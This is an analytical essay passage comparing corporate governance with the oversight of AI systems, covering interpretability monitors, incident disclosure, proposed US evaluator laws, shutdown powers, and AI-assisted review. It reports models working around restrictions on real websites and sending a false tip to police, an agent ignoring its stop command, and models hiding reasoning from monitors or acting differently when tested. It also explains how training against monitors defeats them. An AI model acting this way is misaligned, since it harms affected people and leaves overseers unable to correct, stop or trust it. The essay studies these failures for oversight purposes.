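People can also do more about an AI system than the comparison suggests. A newer model nearly closed the gap between group and single agent on two of Shen's three kinds of task. A developer can also replace every member of an AI organisation overnight, which no bank can do with its staff. But the gap on the third kind of task did not change, and the researchers learned this only because they tested the group as well as its members.

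## What corporate oversight implies for the oversight of AI systems

Shen's researchers could read every message their AI consultancy produced, whereas no board can read everything its company writes. They scored the group's proposals and read its emails, which was enough to show that it had lost its ethical limits, even without an explanation of how Claude works inside. The corporate record suggests that people can often oversee AI systems by checking what they produce. But overseers may be slow to act on what they find. JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo had ample records of their own failures, and executives with the power to stop them, long before either bank did so.

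### What developers are trying to understand

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside an AI model. A model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in many steps before it produces an answer. Its developer can read all these numbers, but they aren't labelled with what they mean. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to break models down into components that people could understand, and to describe how those components produce behaviour. Success would have given people the kind of detailed understanding of a model that nobody has of JPMorganChase.

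On December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now favours work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team mainly monitors models for misaligned reasoning that they do not put into words, and traces the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate activations into text look more tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

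In effect, both teams have replaced detailed understanding with supervisory understanding as their immediate goal. A monitor that flags a model for planning to hide a mistake is useful even if nobody can say how the model came to plan it. Lindsey's reasons for the change have as much to do with urgency as with difficulty, so it need not be an admission that nobody will ever understand these systems. Models are misbehaving now, and someone has to find out why. Tracing the cause of one incident is also more like mapping one operation at a time, which Huising's teams managed to do.

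Another, more worrying reason Lindsey gives concerns a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while it works on a problem. Developers have relied on reading these notes, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has also reported that the notes of its GPT-6 Astra are less useful for monitoring than those of an earlier model. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory AI audits, told AP, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing".

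This strengthens premise 4, the claim that governing requires understanding, for AI systems. People could supervise firms without understanding them in detail partly because failures left evidence that outsiders could read, such as 500 signatures a day or a dispute over collateral. If a capable model's failures leave less evidence in what it writes, its overseers may need to understand some of its internal workings just to notice those failures.

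A model's activations have an advantage over its written reasoning, which resembles a subordinate's report to his boss. Nobody composes activations for a reader, so they are closer to the prices that JPMorgan Chase's trading partners quoted independently of the London office. A developer could lose this advantage by training a model until its monitors stopped raising alarms. By Goodhart's law, a lack of alarms would then no longer be good evidence that the model behaves well.

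Predictive understanding is limited too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that developers can't test a model in every situation it might meet, so they rely on a sample of artificial ones. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, though not necessarily better. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. The tests are therefore a reasonable way to judge which of two models is safer, but they don't reliably predict how often either will misbehave.

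### Who reports the failures

Wells Fargo's directors asked how many staff the bank had dismissed and got a partial figure, and Teligent's managers chose which news their board heard. The lesson for AI is that the people or systems being overseen should not choose what their overseers learn. With AI, the model and the company that makes it could each make that choice.

Models are easier to watch than employees in this respect, because a developer can keep a full transcript of what a model wrote and did, but somebody has to read it. In 2026 several Claude models attacked real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, the earliest incidents dated from April. Staff began reviewing transcripts on July 23, found the problem, and stopped all such tests the same day. The company told the public a week later,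 as Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The evidence had therefore existed for about three months before anyone acted on it.

On October 9, Anthropic (2026) described more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, whose system marked it as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip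 "unacceptable".

Two months is quick compared with the average of about four years that failures at American banking groups took to cause a loss. Anthropic also published an embarrassing report that few outsiders could have written, and companies that punish themselves for candour will be less candid next time. But the police learned of the false tip when Anthropic decided to tell them, and they could not have known to ask. If their spam filter had not caught the tip, detectives might have spent those two months following it up.

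A simple remedy is to tell the people affected as soon as anyone finds the incident, before the company has finished its analysis. Governments are beginning to require something like this for the worst cases. Tam, in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, describes a California law that has required large developers to report critical incidents since January 2026. Tam also describes a New York law that takes effect in January 2027 and yearly independent audits in Illinois from 2028. A spam tip would probably not count as critical, so the company would still decide whether to disclose it.

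The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations told the Senate in a September letter that AI companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models", and called for compulsory, independent audits. The corporate record supports making audits independent, but it doesn't justify dismissing companies' own findings. Citigroup's staff caught the error in its risk-weighted assets, and the bank itself reported most of its sanctions breaches in London. In both cases an outside authority could punish the bank for hiding a problem, which gave its managers a reason to be honest.

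### Evaluators inside AI companies

Several proposals would let outsiders inspect AI companies' work directly. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by three members of the US House of Representatives, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, said that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge the Act the strongest of the three main bills before Congress.

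None of the proposals in the table was law in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Set safety standards, block releases, limit the pace of development |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
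| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) | Recommend changes that a developer must generally make before release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluators, whom developers could pay | Ask a judge to halt a model that threatens an imminent catastrophe |

In one way the SAFE evaluators would have more power than bank examiners. Examiners usually find a weakness after a bank has had it for a while, and then give the bank time to fix it. A SAFE evaluator would see a model before anyone relied on it, and the government could keep it off the market. But examiners have many possible responses between a private finding and a public order. The SAFE sponsors have mentioned civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. If the final bill offers few responses between these, evaluators will find many weaknesses that warrant neither, and by Ashby's law of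 requisite variety they will handle some of them badly.

AI companies would also have more evaluators per employee than banks have examiners. About five companies develop the most advanced American models. If the government put twenty evaluators in a company with 5,000 staff, there would be one for every 250 employees, whereas JPMorgan Chase had roughly one examiner for every 2,900 in recent years. But headcount is a poor measure of how much work evaluators would have to check at a company whose AI agents write much of its code.

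The harder problem is finding people who can do the job. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, points out that most researchers able to evaluate the best models work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. The FAA had the same difficulty with aircraft and solved it by letting Boeing's employees act on its behalf. The government would pay the SAFE evaluators, which avoids the worst part of that arrangement, having overseers paid by the company they oversee. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could pay its own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who wanted the contract renewed would still have a reason to please the developer, as auditors do with their clients.

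A shortage of evaluators can also make a strict rule lenient. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which a government body would have to test each model before release, but a developer could release the model anyway if the tests ran late. The American AI Security Act has a similar clause. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more, after which the developer could go ahead. The deadline protects developers from an idle regulator, but it also benefits them when the regulator is short of staff. The institute thinks a government team assessing about five companies could work faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

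Hashim and colleagues mainly object that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into force, though emergency powers to halt models would start almost at once. Others argue that no amount of inspection is enough. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on November 30 for independent evaluators with "employee-like access", Representative Greg Casar replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems but doubts Amodei's premise that careful management can make the risks acceptable.

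Because blocking a release might cost the company a fortune, even evaluators with good access might wait for certainty, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did. Access would help only if the law also settled who must decide, and by when. OpenAI has started to let in evaluators of some kind voluntarily, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197*, but a company can withdraw access it grants voluntarily.

### Limits that do not depend on an explanation

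An AI company has already faced something like the cap on Wells Fargo. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The government used export controls, the rules on which technology companies may supply to foreigners. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that access to two models stopped on June 12, the government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and customers had the models back the next day. Whether or not the decision was right, officials could stop the models without being able to explain how they worked.

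Some proposed powers look like this but require much more understanding. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if the risk were foreseeable and imminent, and could cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend a model. Officials would need to predict what the model was about to do, which even its developer may be unable to do. Bank examiners who must show that a weakness could materially harm a bank face a milder version of this problem. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it legally harder than it is today to keep a dangerous model off the market. But a power this disruptive needs some check against political misuse, and a judge is a reasonable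 one.

Six weeks later Amodei asked for much more. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei wants regulators to be able to block releases, training and internal use when they judge the risk unacceptable. He has also suggested that a company wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a powerful new model to develop the next one. This rule would be easy to check, since an inspector would need only two dates and a record of which model did the work. But it would do little to prevent harm from models already in use.

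The SAFE draft would allow the government to limit the growth of either a model's capabilities or the "inputs" to its development, which presumably include computing power. Inputs would be much easier for regulators to check, because they can count chips and measure electricity. Limits on capabilities address people's fears more directly, but they rely on tests, and a company under such a limit would have a reason to test less rigorously. Bank regulators face the same choice between a measure that is easy to check and one closer to the actual risk when they set capital requirements, and American regulators use both.

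A limit on an AI system is of little use if the system keeps running after someone orders it to stop. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, one OpenAI agent did not respond to its stop command, and people had to intervene by hand. The AI Kill Switch Act, one of the bills that Kyler (2026) describes in *Legislation to control AI is promising*, would require developers to build a working shutdown mechanism into their most advanced systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or a shutdown. Kyler doubts that such safeguards would work on systems capable of deception. Having inspectors order a shutdown without notice and measure how long it takes would be a sensible precaution.

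Smaller stops may matter more day to day. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that looks for a model trying to break out of a test or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Beer's alarm in Chile was meant to do the same for factories, but it relied on figures the factories supplied. The new program does not rely on the model's own reports, which is a large improvement. Stopping a model cannot undo what it has already done, and no developer can recall a model that people have downloaded to their own computers.

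### Does oversight fail as systems outgrow their overseers?

Bank examiners are about as clever as the bankers they examine, but people who oversee AI may not match the systems they oversee for long. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six existing arrangements to find out whether oversight weakens as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseers. It rates each arrangement strong, adequate, strained or failing on six criteria, including whether people can understand and accept the reasons for decisions, whether those affected can contest the decisions, and whether anyone can correct or stop the system.

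| Arrangement, from least to most capable AI | Criteria rated strained or failing, out of six | Power to correct or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that predict reoffending for American courts | 3 | Adequate |
| US approval of AI medical devices | 1 | Strong |
| The EU's AI Act | 3 | Adequate |
| International nuclear inspections (an analogy, outside the ranking) | 2 | Strained |
| The UK's AI Security Institute | 4 | Failing |
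| AI companies' voluntary commitments | 6 | Strained |

Rost concludes that the reason people cannot see into an AI system changes across the range of systems he studied. At one end, nobody outside the company could inspect the courts' prediction tool because its maker kept it a trade secret, and a court order would have solved that. At the other end, models can recognise when they are being tested, and companies write the standards and judge their own compliance, so forcing companies to publish more would not be enough. He also found that whether overseers could correct or stop a system depended more on their legal powers than on how capable the AI was. He writes that a regulator "can order a system shut down without understanding its internal architecture".

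He acknowledges several weaknesses in the study. He invented the criteria and gave all the ratings himself. The most capable systems also had the youngest and weakest institutions, so the study cannot show whether capability or weak institutions caused the bad ratings. Without the voluntary commitments, the remaining AI cases have 3, 1, 3 and 4 weak ratings, which is not a clear trend. The medical regulator, which has over a century of experience and can order recalls, did better than the courts, although the devices it regulates were more sophisticated.

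One of his judgements is already out of date. He wrote that no institution could compel a leading AI company to withdraw a model, but about two months later the US government compelled one to do so. This supports his broader view that stopping a system depends on legal authority, and it shows that any of the ratings could change.

The most useful part of the study is its comparison with nuclear inspection. Inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium without knowing more physics than the people they inspect. Tests of an AI model can show that it has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Rost concludes that no reform will make AI capabilities countable, and he is probably right. But regulators can count chips, which is another reason to put some of the limits on inputs.

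### Governing the company that governs the system

Boards and regulators govern companies, which in turn govern AI systems, so information about a failure can be lost at two stages. Suppose a company notices 80 per cent of its models' serious failures and reports 80 per cent of those. Its regulator then learns of 64 per cent. If inspectors can independently find half of the rest, the figure rises to 82 per cent, slightly more than the company itself noticed.

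The company can also cause the failure. The Claude models reached the internet during the security tests because Anthropic and a testing partner had misunderstood each other, according to Axios. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same partner had built all the tests involved, and that Claude had been told it was in a simulation. The Revlon payment had a similar cause. A perfect explanation of Claude's activations would not have revealed a misconfigured network, though it might have helped explain why the models continued.

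Directors of AI companies, like directors elsewhere, have complained that they didn't know what their company was doing. Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who voted to remove Sam Altman in 2023, said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. She also said that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, who chaired the board that replaced hers, answered that a review by an outside law firm had found that the board did not dismiss Altman over concerns about product safety. The two accounts can both be true, because directors may dismiss a chief executive they no longer believe without having found a safety problem.

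Dismissing the chief executive is one way a board can govern a company it doesn't understand well, but it has worked poorly in the AI industry. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was back within days. At Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, the board opened an inquiry in November 2026 after press reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Huang resigned on November 12 as the board reportedly prepared to remove him, and that he returned 11 days later, after President Trump had lobbied the directors. Two cases are too few to generalize from, but a board that cannot keep a dismissed executive out has lost its strongest means of getting honest answers.

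The law puts less pressure on these boards to oversee safety than one might expect. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies, so their directors have a Caremark duty. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its share sale, which would make it hard for its directors to call safety a side issue. But the duty has little force over business risks, and as long as few laws set safety standards for AI models, a reckless release may count as a business risk. A binding federal standard would therefore give shareholders a reason to ask what the board knew, in addition to regulating the companies directly.

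Oversight of AI currently depends heavily on what companies choose to do. In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, which AP says relies largely on internal and external auditors. The White House has since told developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted this. Anthropic made this sacrifice voluntarily, and a different chief executive could reverse it.

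### Can AI help the governors?

AI has already found things that people could not have found by reading. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for cases like those in the security tests. At five minutes each, reading them would have taken about 22,000 people a full year. The company has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security faults in its own systems, and Amodei describes the number as typical of what AI is now uncovering across the industry. OpenAI uses AI agents to provoke other models into misbehaving so its staff can see how they fail.

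These tasks suit AI because someone can check the answer, for example by testing whether a security fault lets an intruder in. It is much harder to tell whether three years of flat figures on stamping meant that Boeing's records were unreliable, and someone would have to be able to judge any opinion a model gave.

AI can also overwhelm its users with false alarms. Suppose a program that searches 481 million transcripts wrongly flags one harmless transcript in 10,000. It would produce about 48,000 false alarms, compared with the four cases that Anthropic found. Checking the false alarms at ten minutes each would take more than four people a full year. A second program that wrongly passed on only one false alarm in a hundred could cut the number to about 480. But it would have to make its mistakes for different reasons than the first program, so a copy of the first would not work.

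Overseers cannot do more just because they have more to read. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors would probably not have acted sooner if an AI model had given them ten times as many findings. Executives can also use AI to write even longer board papers with less effort. A director might then use a second model to summarise the padded paper, and would learn less than if someone had written two honest pages.

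AI helps the people overseeing a company most when it makes the original records easier to reach. A director could ask a model to list every product whose defect rate has not improved in three years, or an examiner could ask which units have changed how they value their positions. Each could then check the answer against the documents instead of trusting the model's judgement.

Who controls the model matters as much as what it can do. If executives write the instructions for the model that briefs the directors, they can tilt its reports, as So's profit instruction did, and the model only helps them prepare the board pack faster. The directors would need their own model, preferably from a different supplier, with access to records that managers have not selected. A regulator of AI companies has a harder choice, because the best models for the work come from the companies it regulates. It could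 use an older model whose behaviour is better understood, or check one company's system with another's, though a supplier may be lenient or harsh towards a rival. Either way, it could plant a few known failures among the records and count how many the model finds.
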